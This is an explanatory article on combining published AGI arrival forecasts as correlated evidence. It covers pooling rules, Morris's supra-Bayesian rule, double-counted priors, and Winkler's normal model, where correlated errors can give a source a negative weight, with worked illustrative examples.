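# Combining AGI timeline forecasts as correlated evidence: the supra-Bayesian approach

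## What does it mean to treat an AGI forecast as evidence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work. Nobody knows when, or whether, anyone will build one, but researchers, hobbyist forecasters and company executives have all published dates for it. The supra-Bayesian approach is one of the methods that statisticians and decision analysts have developed, over more than half a century, for combining several forecasts into one. A person using it treats each published forecast as data, like a reading from an imperfect instrument, and updates on all the forecasts together using Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in light of new evidence. The approach suits AGI because the forecasters have mostly looked at the same evidence, so they are liable to be wrong in the same direction.

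As of October 2026, published dates for AGI differ by up to fourteen years. AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. In February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert opinion by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer in October 2026 that AGI could be two to three years off, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) interprets as 2028 or 2029. These forecasts do not all define AGI the same way. Hassabis means a system with the full range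 of human cognitive abilities, as The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) explains, while the Metaculus question has four conditions, one of which concerns robots.

A regulator deciding how quickly to write rules cannot plan around three forecast dates for AGI at once. Winkler (1968), in *The Consensus of Subjective Probability Distributions*, described the general problem of a decision maker who knows little about a quantity, gets a probability distribution from each of several experts, and must form a single distribution to act on. 80,000 Hours does this informally. It puts some weight on every group of experts and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility, though many of the experts doubt it.

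### Arrival distributions and log years

An arrival distribution is a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. It can be drawn as a rising curve whose height at each year is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. The median is the date at which the curve reaches 50%. Other quantiles work the same way, and the 25% and 75% points are the quartiles. On Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), 1,741 forecasters had by August 2025 produced a median of July 2032, with quartiles at November 2027 and December 2041. They therefore saw one chance in four of arrival before the first quartile and one in four of arrival after the second, including a 1.4% chance of arrival after 2199. Quoting only the median leaves out this spread.

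For this reason, Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends that a summary give two points on the curve, never the median alone. He explains that each respondent to a survey supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, then average the curves' probabilities for each year to get the survey's curve.

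Averaging the years themselves gives badly misleading results. AGI cannot arrive in the past, but it can arrive arbitrarily far in the future, so the answers are skewed to the right. In the 2023 round of the survey, some respondents stated how many years would pass before there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. Adamczewski's table shows a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years, because a few people typed enormous numbers.

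Measuring dates in log years deals with much of this. The log-year value of a date is the natural logarithm of the number of years to it from a fixed starting point. Equal steps in log years are equal ratios in ordinary years, so going from 3 years to 6 is the same step as going from 6 to 12, about 0.69. That fits the way people are uncertain about distant events, where "twice as long as I think" and "half as long as I think" feel like mistakes of similar size. For example, the lower Metaculus quartile is 4.6 years before the median and the upper quartile is 9.4 years after it, but the ratios are more even. Counted from August 2025, the median is about 3 times as far away as the lower quartile, and the upper quartile is about 2.4 times as far away as the median.

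The spread of an arrival distribution is then its standard deviation in log years. For example, with a median of 6 years and a spread of 0.8, dividing and multiplying 6 by e^0.8 (about 2.2) gives a range of 2.7 to 13.4 years. If the distribution is normal (bell-shaped) in log years, about 68% of the probability falls in that range.

The starting date affects how a forecast's spread looks. Every calculation below counts from the end of 2026, which puts the Metaculus lower quartile of November 2027 less than a year away. The median is 6 times as far away, so the forecast now looks stretched on the short side. A decision maker has to update old forecasts before putting them on this scale.

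### Averaging the distributions

The oldest way to combine arrival distributions is to pool them, that is, to average them by a fixed rule. Write p₁(t), p₂(t) and so on for the probability density that each source gives to date t, and give each source a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average:

p(t) = w₁p₁(t) + w₂p₂(t) + … + wₙpₙ(t)

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, with a constant k that makes the total probability come to 1:

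p(t) = k × p₁(t)^w₁ × p₂(t)^w₂ × … × pₙ(t)^wₙ

AI Impacts' headline curve is a linear pool in which every respondent has the same weight.

The two rules treat extreme opinions differently. In Adamczewski's example, one expert gives a yes-or-no event a 1% chance and another gives it 10%, so the plain average is 5.5%. If the first expert says 0.1% instead, the average falls only to 5.05%. Under the geometric rule, which for a yes-or-no event means averaging the odds geometrically, the result falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric rule therefore makes sense if the decision maker believes the first expert really can tell one in a hundred from one in a thousand. But a single zero from any source makes the combined probability zero. Adamczewski could not use the geometric rule on the survey because at nearly every year many of the respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or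 1.

As a simplified example, suppose each of the three kinds of source gives a distribution for the number of years from the end of 2026 until AGI, and each distribution is normal in log years. The survey has a median of 16 years and a spread of 1.0, the platform a median of 6 and a spread of 0.8, and the insiders (people at or close to the AI companies) a median of 2.5 and a spread of 0.7. The medians roughly follow the published dates, and the spreads are assumptions. With equal weights, the linear pool has a median of 5.7 years and a spread of 1.13, and the logarithmic pool has a median of 5.0 years and a spread of 0.81. No published study seems to have done this kind of calculation for AGI, so these results are illustrative and not anyone's forecast.

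The linear pool is wider than any of the three distributions it combines, because it turns disagreement between the sources into uncertainty in the result. Some people want that extra width. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that we should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution, and that joining the "short" or the "long" camp is a mistake.

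Pools also have a good record elsewhere. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) review five decades of research and find that equal-weight averages are remarkably hard to beat, even with methods that should in theory do better. This is a serious argument for averaging, and anyone proposing a more elaborate method has to answer it.

A pool cannot distinguish new evidence from old, because its formula doesn't account for how the sources came by their views. If two sources publish identical arrival distributions, either pool returns that same distribution, whatever the weights. This is right if the second source merely copied the first. If the second source did its own independent work, the result is underconfident, because two separate investigations that reach the same answer ought to make a decision maker more confident than one would.

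### Asking how likely the forecasts would be

The supra-Bayesian decision maker does not average the forecasts. They ask, for each possible true date, how probable it is that the sources would have published these particular forecasts if that date were the true one. This probability, taken as a function of the true date, is the likelihood. Bayes' theorem then says:

p(t | f₁, …, fₙ) ∝ p(t) × L(f₁, …, fₙ | t)

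Here p(t) is the decision maker's distribution before reading the forecasts (the prior), f₁ to fₙ are the published forecasts, L is the likelihood, and ∝ means "proportional to". The left-hand side is the decision maker's distribution after reading them (the posterior). The decision analyst Peter Morris worked out this way of using experts in the 1970s.

Suppose the decision maker has only the platform's median forecast of 6 years, and thinks the errors in such forecasts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8 log years. A forecast of 6 years is most probable if the true wait is 6 years. It is 69% as probable if the true wait is 12 years, and 22% as probable if it is 24. To get the posterior, the decision maker multiplies each of these relative probabilities by the prior for that wait and rescales the results. With a flat prior in log years, the posterior has a median of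 6 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 log years.

So far, this method gives the same answer as the platform, with more steps. But it lets the decision maker use what they know about the source. If insiders always forecast exactly half the true wait, their forecasts are always wrong, but they are perfect evidence because doubling them gives the true wait. 80,000 Hours reasons a little like this about company leaders. It notes that they have been too optimistic in the past and guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, though maybe only by a few years. Someone using a pool would have to adjust the leaders' distribution by hand before averaging it, or else give it a smaller weight, which is a different correction.

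Treating a forecast as evidence also makes it natural to admit how noisy it can be. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines doing every task is 2042, but for automating every occupation it is 2098. Portfolio reports that the researchers themselves find the reason for so large a gap unclear. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so much of the 56-year difference presumably comes from the wording of the question rather than from views about AI.

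### Two thermometers in the sun

With more than one source, the decision maker must also judge how the sources' errors are correlated. A source's forecast error is its median minus the true value, in log years, just as a thermometer's error is its reading minus the true air temperature. If two thermometers hang side by side on a wall that catches the sun, each one's error has two parts. One is the sun's effect, which changes from day to day and is the same for both. The other is the instrument's own small flaw, which is unrelated to the other thermometer's flaw.

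Suppose the sun's average effect is known and already subtracted, and the remaining effect has a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Each thermometer's own flaw has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The variance of an error is its average squared size, which is the standard deviation squared, and the variances of unrelated errors add up. So each thermometer's total error has a variance of 9 + 1 = 10, or a standard deviation of 3.16 degrees. The covariance of the two thermometers' errors is the average of their product, which is 9 because the sun's effect is the only part they share. The correlation, a number between −1 and 1, is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is 9/10, or 0.9.

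Averaging the two readings halves the variance from the thermometers' separate flaws, from 1 to 0.5, but doesn't reduce the error from the sun, which they share. The average has a variance of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 3.08 degrees, barely better than one thermometer alone. If the two errors had been unrelated, averaging would have cut the standard deviation to 2.24 degrees. Averaging a thousand thermometers on the same wall would still leave a standard deviation of about 3 degrees.

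Suppose two thermometers on the same sunny wall agree to within half a degree. The sun affects both readings equally, so its effect cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the thermometers are well made, but not of how hot the wall is.

AGI forecasters have all read the same benchmark results and company announcements, and often each other's forecasts, so they can make the same mistakes. Francis Galton's 1906 average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the truth. A crowd can be that accurate when some of its members guess too high and others too low. Wang and colleagues point out that forecasts rarely fall so evenly on both sides of the truth, because the people and models behind them usually work from overlapping information.

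The table combines two AGI forecasts, each with a median of 6 years and an error with a standard deviation of 0.8 log years, assuming the decision maker starts from a flat prior. The combined median is 6 years in every row. As in the earlier example, the numbers are illustrative.

| Evidence | Spread in log years | Middle 68% of the distribution | Chance of AGI within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.80 | 2.7 to 13.4 years | 19% |
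| Two forecasts, unrelated errors | 0.57 | 3.4 to 10.6 years | 11% |
| Two forecasts, correlation 0.5 | 0.69 | 3.0 to 12.0 years | 16% |
| Two forecasts, correlation 0.9 | 0.78 | 2.8 to 13.1 years | 19% |

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the decision maker treats the errors as unrelated, they count nearly the same evidence twice. Their probability of AGI by the end of 2029 drops from 19% to 11%, and their probability of a wait longer than 12 years drops by the same amount, although they have learned almost nothing. Double counting can leave the median unchanged while making very early and very late arrival seem too unlikely, which matters to a regulator worried about a very early arrival.

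The owner of the thermometers could find the figure of 0.9 by comparing both with a third one in the shade for a few weeks. No such check exists for AGI forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that experts necessarily lack a track record on AGI itself, which makes it hard to judge how well calibrated they are. It is also hard to judge how correlated their errors are, because AGI has not arrived and nobody has yet observed any errors in forecasts of it. A decision maker has to estimate the correlation from indirect evidence, such as the forecasters' predictions of AI milestones that have already happened, and from judgement about what each forecaster has read.

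## How did Morris use Bayes' theorem to combine experts?

In 1968 Winkler suggested several methods for merging experts' distributions into one, which the decision maker could then use in a Bayesian analysis. Morris proposed using Bayes' theorem for the merging as well. His paper *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (1974) presented what he called the first theory of expert advice "wholly consistent with the Bayesian or subjectivist view of probability", the view that a probability measures a person's degree of belief.

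In 1974, Morris defined an expert broadly, as "a person who provides a judgment concerning uncertain matters" (quoted in DeGroot, *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, 1987). A Metaculus forecaster with no credentials qualifies. The value of the forecast then depends on what the decision maker believes about the forecaster.

Morris' update has the same form as the one for published medians, except that the data are now whole arrival distributions:

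p(t | g₁, …, gₙ) ∝ p(t) × f(g₁, …, gₙ | t)

Here p(t) is still the prior, gᵢ is the probability density that source i states over the date, and f is the joint likelihood of all the stated densities. If the decision maker suspects that two sources copy each other, the joint likelihood has to reflect this, because no other part of the formula can.

### One calibrated expert

Assessing f is laborious even for one expert, because the decision maker has to judge the probability of a whole curve at every possible date. In a sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments* (1977), Morris proved that the answer is simple if the expert is calibrated. The likelihood is then proportional to the expert's own density, so the decision maker multiplies that density by their prior, date by date, and rescales the result:

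p(t | g) ∝ p(t) × g(t)

Suppose a regulator's own prior has a median of 12 years from the end of 2026 and a spread of 1.0 log years, and a calibrated expert states a median of 6 years and a spread of 0.8. If both distributions are normal in log years, the product has a median of 7.9 years and a spread of 0.62. The median ends up nearer the expert's because the expert's distribution is narrower. (The AGI figures in this section are again illustrative.)

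Whether an expert is calibrated, in the sense used here, depends on z, the probability they gave to AGI arriving by the date when it actually arrives. If they gave a 30% chance of arrival by then, z is 0.3. Statisticians call z the probability integral transform. The expert is calibrated if z is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so that AGI arrives before the expert's 10% point one time in ten, before the 25% point one time in four, and so on.

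For example, suppose the expert always states a bell curve with a spread of 0.8 log years and only the median changes. If the expert is calibrated, their errors follow a bell curve of the same width. The likelihood of them saying 6 years when the truth is 12 is then the height of that curve 0.69 log years from its centre, which is also the height of their stated density at 12 years.

The argument needs the expert to be calibrated whatever the true date is, which is a stronger condition than being calibrated on average. A forecaster could give the same distribution for every new technology, copied from the historical record of how long inventions take. Over many technologies, the true date would fall before their 25% point one time in four. But their forecast for AGI would contain no information about AGI in particular, so a decision maker would be wrong to multiply a prior by it as if it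 did.

The width of the expert's distribution must also be uninformative about the date by itself. If forecasters tend to become more certain as an event gets close, a narrow distribution is evidence that the date is near, and the simple product leaves that evidence out. Lastly, given the true date, the expert's error must be unrelated to any error in the decision maker's prior. This condition is the hardest to believe for AGI, because the regulator and the expert have probably read the same news.

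DeGroot uses "well calibrated" in a different sense. For him, an expert is well calibrated if you would adopt their probability as your own, because you think they know everything relevant that you know and reason as you would with their training. If the expert in the example were well calibrated in this sense, the regulator should accept 6 years and a spread of 0.8, rather than multiply the expert's distribution by their own prior and move to 7.9 years. *Calibration and the Expert Problem* (1986) argues that concepts such as calibration cannot usefully be defined independently of the decision maker. The example supports this, since the right answer depends on whether the regulator knows anything that the expert doesn't.

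Morris also described how to calibrate experts who are not calibrated, using the decision maker's own judgement. In a simple version of the idea, suppose the regulator thinks that insiders tend to expect AGI too soon. The insiders' distribution has a median of 2.5 years and a spread of 0.7, so it divides the future into four equally probable periods, with boundaries at 1.6, 2.5 and 4.0 years. The regulator believes the probabilities of AGI arriving in these periods are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. They divide each of these by 25%, which gives 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and multiply the insiders' density in each period by the matching number. With a flat prior, the median moves from 2.5 to 3.4 years.

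### Several experts and their joint calibration

With several experts, Morris' rule keeps the product and adds one more term. Mitchell (2013), in *The Recalibrated and Copula Opinion Pools*, writes it for two experts, and for any number it becomes:

p(t | g₁, …, gₙ) ∝ p(t) × c(z₁, …, zₙ) × g₁(t) × … × gₙ(t)

Here zᵢ is the height of source i's curve at date t, and c is the joint calibration function, which accounts for each expert's miscalibration and for how their errors are related. If the experts are calibrated and their errors are unrelated, c equals 1 at every date and the rule becomes a plain product. Mitchell points out that this product is a logarithmic pool in which every source has a weight of 1, whereas the weights in an ordinary pool add up to 1.

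That difference in weights has a large effect on the spread. In the earlier example of a survey, a platform and a group of insiders, the equal-weight logarithmic pool had a median of 5.0 years and a spread of 0.81. The plain product, with a flat prior, has the same median but a spread of only 0.47. It gives a 0.7% chance that AGI will take longer than 16 years, although 16 years is the survey's median. That seems far too confident for three sources that disagree so much. The mistake is setting c to 1, since the three groups don't work from separate evidence.

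Experts have to be checked together as well as individually. DeGroot gives an example of two forecasters who each only ever say 25% or 75%. On 16 typical occasions, both say 25% once, both say 75% nine times, and they disagree six times, three in each direction. The event happens on all ten occasions when they agree and on none of the six when they disagree. Each forecaster is well calibrated individually, since the event happens on one of the four occasions when they say 25% and on nine of the twelve when they say 75%. But someone who knows the joint pattern can predict the event perfectly, and should be certain of it when both forecasters say 25%, whereas any average of the two forecasts would be 25%.

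The errors of AGI forecasters probably follow a more ordinary pattern, in which the sources tend to be too early together or too late together. The table uses the earlier pair of forecasts, with a median of 6 years, a spread of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.5, and assumes their errors are jointly normal. It shows how the terms of Morris' rule vary by date, with each column relative to its value at 6 years.

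| True wait | One forecast's density | Product of the two densities | Joint calibration function | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.7 or 13.4 years | 0.607 | 0.368 | 1.40 | 0.513 |
| 1.2 or 29.7 years | 0.135 | 0.018 | 3.79 | 0.069 |

The product treats the two forecasts as independent evidence, so it makes distant dates very improbable. The joint calibration function raises their probability again, because two forecasters with related errors could easily both be wrong in the same direction. Multiplying the two columns gives the last column, a bell curve in log years with the same spread of 0.69 as before.

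Morris called the result of this multiplication a composite probability function. He proved that it always exists and that the decision maker should treat it as if a single calibrated expert had stated it. Someone with a panel of experts therefore has to work out the composite and then multiply it by their own prior. In principle, one agency could work out a composite for AGI timelines, and several regulators with different priors could use it, as long as they all accepted the agency's view of how the sources' errors are related.

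### Counting the same prior twice

The rule can go wrong even with honest experts who have done their work well, if they started from the same beliefs as the decision maker. Suppose a regulator and an expert both start with a median of 20 years and a standard deviation of 1.0 log years. The expert then does research that on its own points to 5 years, also with a standard deviation of 1.0 log years, and combines it with the prior using Bayes' theorem. Because the evidence and the prior are equally precise, the expert's new median is halfway between them in log years, at 10 years, and the standard deviation falls to 0.71.

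The regulator has done no research. The expert started from the same prior and has seen more evidence, so the regulator should adopt the expert's distribution unchanged. But if the regulator treats the expert as calibrated in Morris' sense, they will multiply that distribution by their own prior. This counts the prior twice, because the expert's forecast already includes it.

Now add a second expert who starts from the same prior and does separate research that happens to point to 5 years as well. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, derive the correct rule for experts who share a prior with the decision maker and have independent evidence:

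p(t | g₁, …, gₙ) ∝ p(t)^(1−n) × g₁(t) × … × gₙ(t)

With one expert, the prior drops out of the formula, leaving only the expert's forecast. With two experts, the decision maker multiplies their forecasts and divides by the prior once.

| Distribution | Median | Spread in log years | Chance of AGI within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 20 years | 1.00 | 8% |
| One expert's forecast, adopted unchanged (correct) | 10 years | 0.71 | 16% |
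| One expert's forecast times the prior | 12.6 years | 0.58 | 5% |
| Two experts' forecasts times the prior | 11.5 years | 0.45 | 3% |
| Two experts' forecasts with a flat prior | 10 years | 0.50 | 8% |
| Two experts' forecasts divided by the prior (correct) | 7.9 years | 0.58 | 21% |

When the regulator multiplies one expert's forecast by the prior, their probability of AGI within five years falls from 8% to 5%, even though the research pointed to an early date and the expert's own figure is 16%. The forecast already includes the prior, so multiplying counts the prior twice, which pulls the median back towards 20 years and makes the distribution too narrow. With two experts the mistake is worse, because the regulator counts the prior three times.

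If a regulator who knows little adopts a flat prior, this removes only the regulator's copy of the original prior. The two experts' forecasts each still contain it, so the calculation counts it twice instead of once. The correct median of 7.9 years is earlier than either expert's because each expert has seen one piece of evidence pointing to 5 years, and the regulator can use both.

To apply the correct rule, the regulator needs to know what the experts believed before they looked at the evidence. AGI forecasters seldom publish this, and many couldn't say. The formula also assumes that they all start from the same prior, which they don't. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* (1986) identifies this kind of dependence as an essential weakness of the simple product, because the rule gives the decision maker no way to model how their own assessment is related to the expert's. One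 remedy is to treat the prior as another source whose errors correlate with the others'.

### The trouble with the likelihood

Simon French, Dennis Lindley, and Genest and Zidek (*Combining Probability Distributions*, 1986) all judged Bayesian updating the most suitable method for a decision maker who consults a panel of experts. Its main attraction is that the decision maker updates on expert opinions by the same rule as on any other evidence, and has to state what they assume about the experts.

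Another advantage is that the decision maker can correct a biased expert instead of ignoring them, as with the insiders who always forecast half the true wait. Hartley and French (2020), in *A Bayesian method for calibration and aggregation of expert judgement*, contrast this with Roger Cooke's Classical model, the most widely used form of linear pool. Cooke's method scores experts on test questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who are accurate and precise, so an expert who is always wrong by the same amount has little influence. In many of its applications, most of the experts get no weight, and often a single expert gets all of it.

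Averaging can also be seen as Bayesian reasoning with part of the likelihood missing. In *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, Genest and Schervish (1985) consider experts who each give a probability for one event. They show that a linear pool follows from Bayes' theorem if the decision maker specifies only the probability they expect each expert to give on average, and requires the result to satisfy a consistency condition. So someone who uses a linear pool is still making assumptions about the experts.

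The main objection is that almost nobody can write down the full likelihood. Suppose a survey, a platform and a group of insiders each publish only a median and a spread. For each possible date of AGI, the decision maker needs a joint distribution for these six numbers. Even a normal distribution needs six averages, six standard deviations and fifteen correlations, and these might depend on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060. The problem is harder still when the sources publish whole curves. Koliander and colleagues point out that the likelihood is then a probability distribution over an infinite-dimensional space of functions, so practical models describe each curve by a few numbers.

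In 1977 Morris named "the construction of general models of expert dependence" as a challenge for the future, and Mitchell, quoting him in 2013, thought that it still was one. In 1983 Morris tried to get round the problem by proposing a set of axioms, basic conditions that any reasonable method should meet, and deriving a multiplicative rule from them without assessing a complicated likelihood. *Management Science* published four papers in response in 1986, with an introduction, *Expert Resolution*, and a rejoinder. One of the four, *Another Look at an Axiomatic Approach to Expert Resolution*, rejects one of the axioms because it leads to a conflict between the discrete and continuous cases. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* makes the more damaging criticism that Morris' rule needs a calibrated expert, and that calibrating an expert properly requires the decision maker to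 do the work the axioms were meant to avoid.

That criticism seems right to the extent that the joint calibration function, c, is the likelihood in another form. Once the decision maker has the experts' densities, c contains all the remaining information in the likelihood. The decision maker still has to assess c, but Morris' rule makes the task easier to think about, because a person can try to answer a question like "how often are these two forecasters too early together?"

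The usual reply is that the decision maker can take a ready-made likelihood and fill in its numbers. Winkler's 1981 model assumes that the experts' errors are jointly normal, and copula models loosen that assumption. Hierarchical models estimate each expert's tendencies together with those of the group. Hartley and French describe one that sorts experts into groups of similar thinkers but gives no method for deciding who belongs in which group. Another corrects each expert's overconfidence but doesn't combine the corrected forecasts. Their own method assigns experts to groups, corrects for overconfidence and combines the forecasts, and they tried it on data from studies of health insurance and of the transmission of chronic wasting disease.

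Choosing a convenient model can hide the difficulty without solving it. Hartley and French report that early Bayesian models treated experts as interchangeable, ignored calibration, and often produced very narrow, overconfident distributions. They add that Bayesian methods are less common in practice than pools, partly because the results are too sensitive to the analyst's inputs.

Anyone using a ready-made model must also decide where its numbers should come from. Mitchell could estimate how the errors of two UK inflation forecasts were related by comparing each forecast with the official figure, which was published repeatedly. Hartley and French also rely on questions whose answers are already known. Even the simplest normal model needs three variances and three correlations to combine a survey, a platform and a group of insiders, and for AGI there are no past errors from which to estimate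 them.

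## How does the normal model handle correlated errors?

A full likelihood is difficult to write down, but the decision maker can make the task easier by assuming its shape. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a model that allows for dependence between sources and worked it out for jointly normal errors, meaning that each error follows a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the errors. The decision maker then has to supply only the variance of each source's error and the covariance of each pair, which is three numbers for a survey and a platform.

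Others had found much the same formulas before. In the review *Combining forecasts*, Clemen (1989) notes that Halperin worked out in 1961 which combination of several estimates has the smallest squared error, and that Geisser derived the Bayesian equivalent in 1965. Particle physicists use the same weights to combine measurements from different experiments, and call the result the best linear unbiased estimate (BLUE). Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, traces BLUE back to the 1930s. The physicists' experience is useful here because the weights can look very strange.

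### From the matrix to the weights

Let θ be the natural logarithm of the true wait in years, and xᵢ the natural logarithm of source i's median, so source i's error is xᵢ − θ. The error covariance matrix, S, has a row and a column for each source. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the errors, and the entry in row i and column j is the covariance of the errors of sources i and j.

The formula for a joint normal distribution uses the inverse of S, which is the matrix that turns S into the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere) when the two are multiplied. If aᵢⱼ stands for the entries of the inverse, the likelihood is:

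L(x₁, …, xₙ | θ) ∝ exp(−½ × the sum over all i and j of aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − θ)(xⱼ − θ))

With a flat prior, the posterior is the same expression as a function of θ. Now multiply out the brackets and collect the terms that contain θ. The coefficient of θ² is A, the sum of all the entries of the inverse. The coefficient of −2θ is r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ, where rᵢ is the sum of row i of the inverse. Completing the square gives:

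p(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ exp(−½A(θ − μ)²), where μ = (r₁x₁ + … + rₙxₙ)/A

The combined forecast is a bell curve centred on μ, with variance 1/A. Each source's weight is its row sum divided by the total, wᵢ = rᵢ/A, so the weights add up to 1. In ordinary years rather than log-years, the combined median is the weighted geometric average of the sources' medians.

For example, take the survey with a median of 16 years and the platform with a median of 6 years. Suppose the standard deviations of their errors are 1.0 and 0.8 log years, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.4. (The AGI calculations here are illustrative too.)

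| S | Survey | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Platform | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Inverting a table of this size means swapping the two diagonal entries, changing the sign of the other two, and dividing all four entries by the product of the diagonal entries minus the square of the covariance. Here the divisor is 0.64 − 0.16 = 0.48.

| Inverse of S | Survey | Platform | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
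| Survey | 1.33 | −0.83 | 0.50 |
| Platform | −0.83 | 2.08 | 1.25 |

The row sums total 1.75, so the survey's weight is 0.50/1.75 = 0.29 and the platform's is 0.71. The combined median is 7.9 years. The variance is 1/1.75 = 0.57, so the spread is 0.76 log years.

The spread of the combined forecast depends only on S, so it doesn't change with the forecasts. If the survey's median were 600 years, the combined median would move to about 22 years, but the spread would still be 0.76, whereas a linear pool would become much wider. The normal model always gives a single bell curve, however far apart the sources are. Some copula models can give a distribution with two peaks.

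### What goes into the matrix

S holds the decision maker's own view of the errors, and the derivation does not use the sources' published spreads. The decision maker might put those spreads into S, as in the example, but only because they think the sources judge their own uncertainty well. Suppose instead that a regulator thinks platform forecasters are overconfident and sets the standard deviation of the platform's error at 1.2 instead of the published 0.8. With the correlation still at 0.5, the survey's weight rises from 0.29 to 0.68, and the combined median moves from 7.9 to 11.7 years.

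The errors must also average zero, which they won't if a source is biased. If the decision maker knows the bias, they subtract it from the source's log median before combining. For example, if they think the platform's dates are typically too early by a factor of 1.5, they replace its 6 years with 9, and the combined median goes from 7.9 to 10.6 years. If they aren't sure of the size of the bias, they also add its variance to the source's variance in S. A standard deviation of 0.41 log years for the bias, which is as large as the correction, raises the platform's variance from 0.64 to 0.80. This gives the platform less weight and raises the combined median to 11.3 years.

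Some methods account for bias in the weights instead of correcting it first. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026), on predicting how much work software projects will take, uses a matrix of the average products of the raw errors, so each entry is the covariance plus the product of two biases. This makes sense if nobody can say in advance what the biases are, but it treats a predictable error as noise. The insiders who always forecast half the true wait would get less weight, however useful their forecasts are.

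The same formula can include an informative prior. The decision maker treats the prior as another source, with its median as the forecast, and adds a row and column to S with its variance on the diagonal. Suppose the regulator from earlier, whose prior has a median of 12 years and a spread of 1.0, reads only the platform's forecast. If the prior's error is unrelated to the platform's, their covariance is zero, and the result is a median of 7.9 years with a spread of 0.62, the same as multiplying the two distributions. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the regulator and the forecasters read the same news, the median is 7.3 years and the spread is 0.76.

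Log years matter here too, because in ordinary years a forecaster who is typically wrong by some percentage makes bigger errors on longer waits. Lista shows that BLUE can then give a biased answer, because a measurement that happens to come out low also looks more precise and so gets too much weight. Suppose two unrelated forecasts of 16 and 6 years could each be wrong by 50%. In ordinary years, their standard deviations are 8 and 3, and the weighted average is 7.2 years. In log years, their standard deviations are equal, and the combined median is 9.8 years. The ordinary-year average is lower because it gives the 6-year forecast more weight only for being shorter.

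### Two forecasts ten years apart

With two sources, the weights and the variance reduce to short formulas. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of the survey's and the platform's errors, and ρ for their correlation:

weight on the survey = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

combined variance = σ₁²σ₂²(1 − ρ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Only the correlation changes in the table. The survey stays at 16 years with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the platform stays at 6 years with a standard deviation of 0.8.

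| Correlation | Weight on the survey | Weight on the platform | Combined median | Spread in log years | Middle 68% of the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 8.8 years | 0.62 | 4.7 to 16.4 years |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 7.9 years | 0.76 | 3.7 to 16.9 years |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 6.0 years | 0.80 | 2.7 to 13.4 years |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 1.40 | 4.1 years | 0.78 | 1.9 to 8.8 years |
| 0.95 | −1 | 2 | 2.3 years | 0.72 | 1.1 to 4.6 years |

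Winkler described the combined distribution as "quite sensitive to the degree of dependence". In the table, raising the correlation from 0.8 to 0.9 brings the median forward by almost two years, and it would be hard to say which value better describes the errors of AGI forecasters.

In the earlier example, both forecasts were 6 years, so the correlation changed only the spread. Here the forecasts differ, so the correlation also changes the median. When the correlation is above 0.8, the combined median is earlier than either forecast.

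### Why a weight turns negative

The denominator of the survey's weight is the variance of the difference between the two errors, which is always positive. The weight is therefore negative when the numerator is, which happens when ρσ₁σ₂ > σ₂², or ρ > σ₂/σ₁. In general, the less precise of two sources gets a negative weight when the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which here is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. If the two standard deviations are equal, the ratio is 1 and neither weight can be negative.

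The example of the two thermometers on a wall shows why this can make sense. Suppose the sun heats the first thermometer twice as much as the second, and they read 26 and 23 degrees. If the sun is the only source of error, the 3-degree gap equals the amount by which the sun has heated the second thermometer, so the true temperature is 20 degrees, which is below both readings. Since 20 = 2 × 23 − 26, the second thermometer has a weight of 2 and the first has a weight of −1.

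The decision maker can't see the error that AGI forecasts share, but can estimate it from the gap between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the formulas imply that the platform's error is on average 0.4 times the gap. The gap between 16 and 6 years is 0.98 log years, so the platform's 6-year forecast is probably too late by 0.39 log years, or a factor of 1.48. Dividing 6 by 1.48 gives the 4.1 years in the table.

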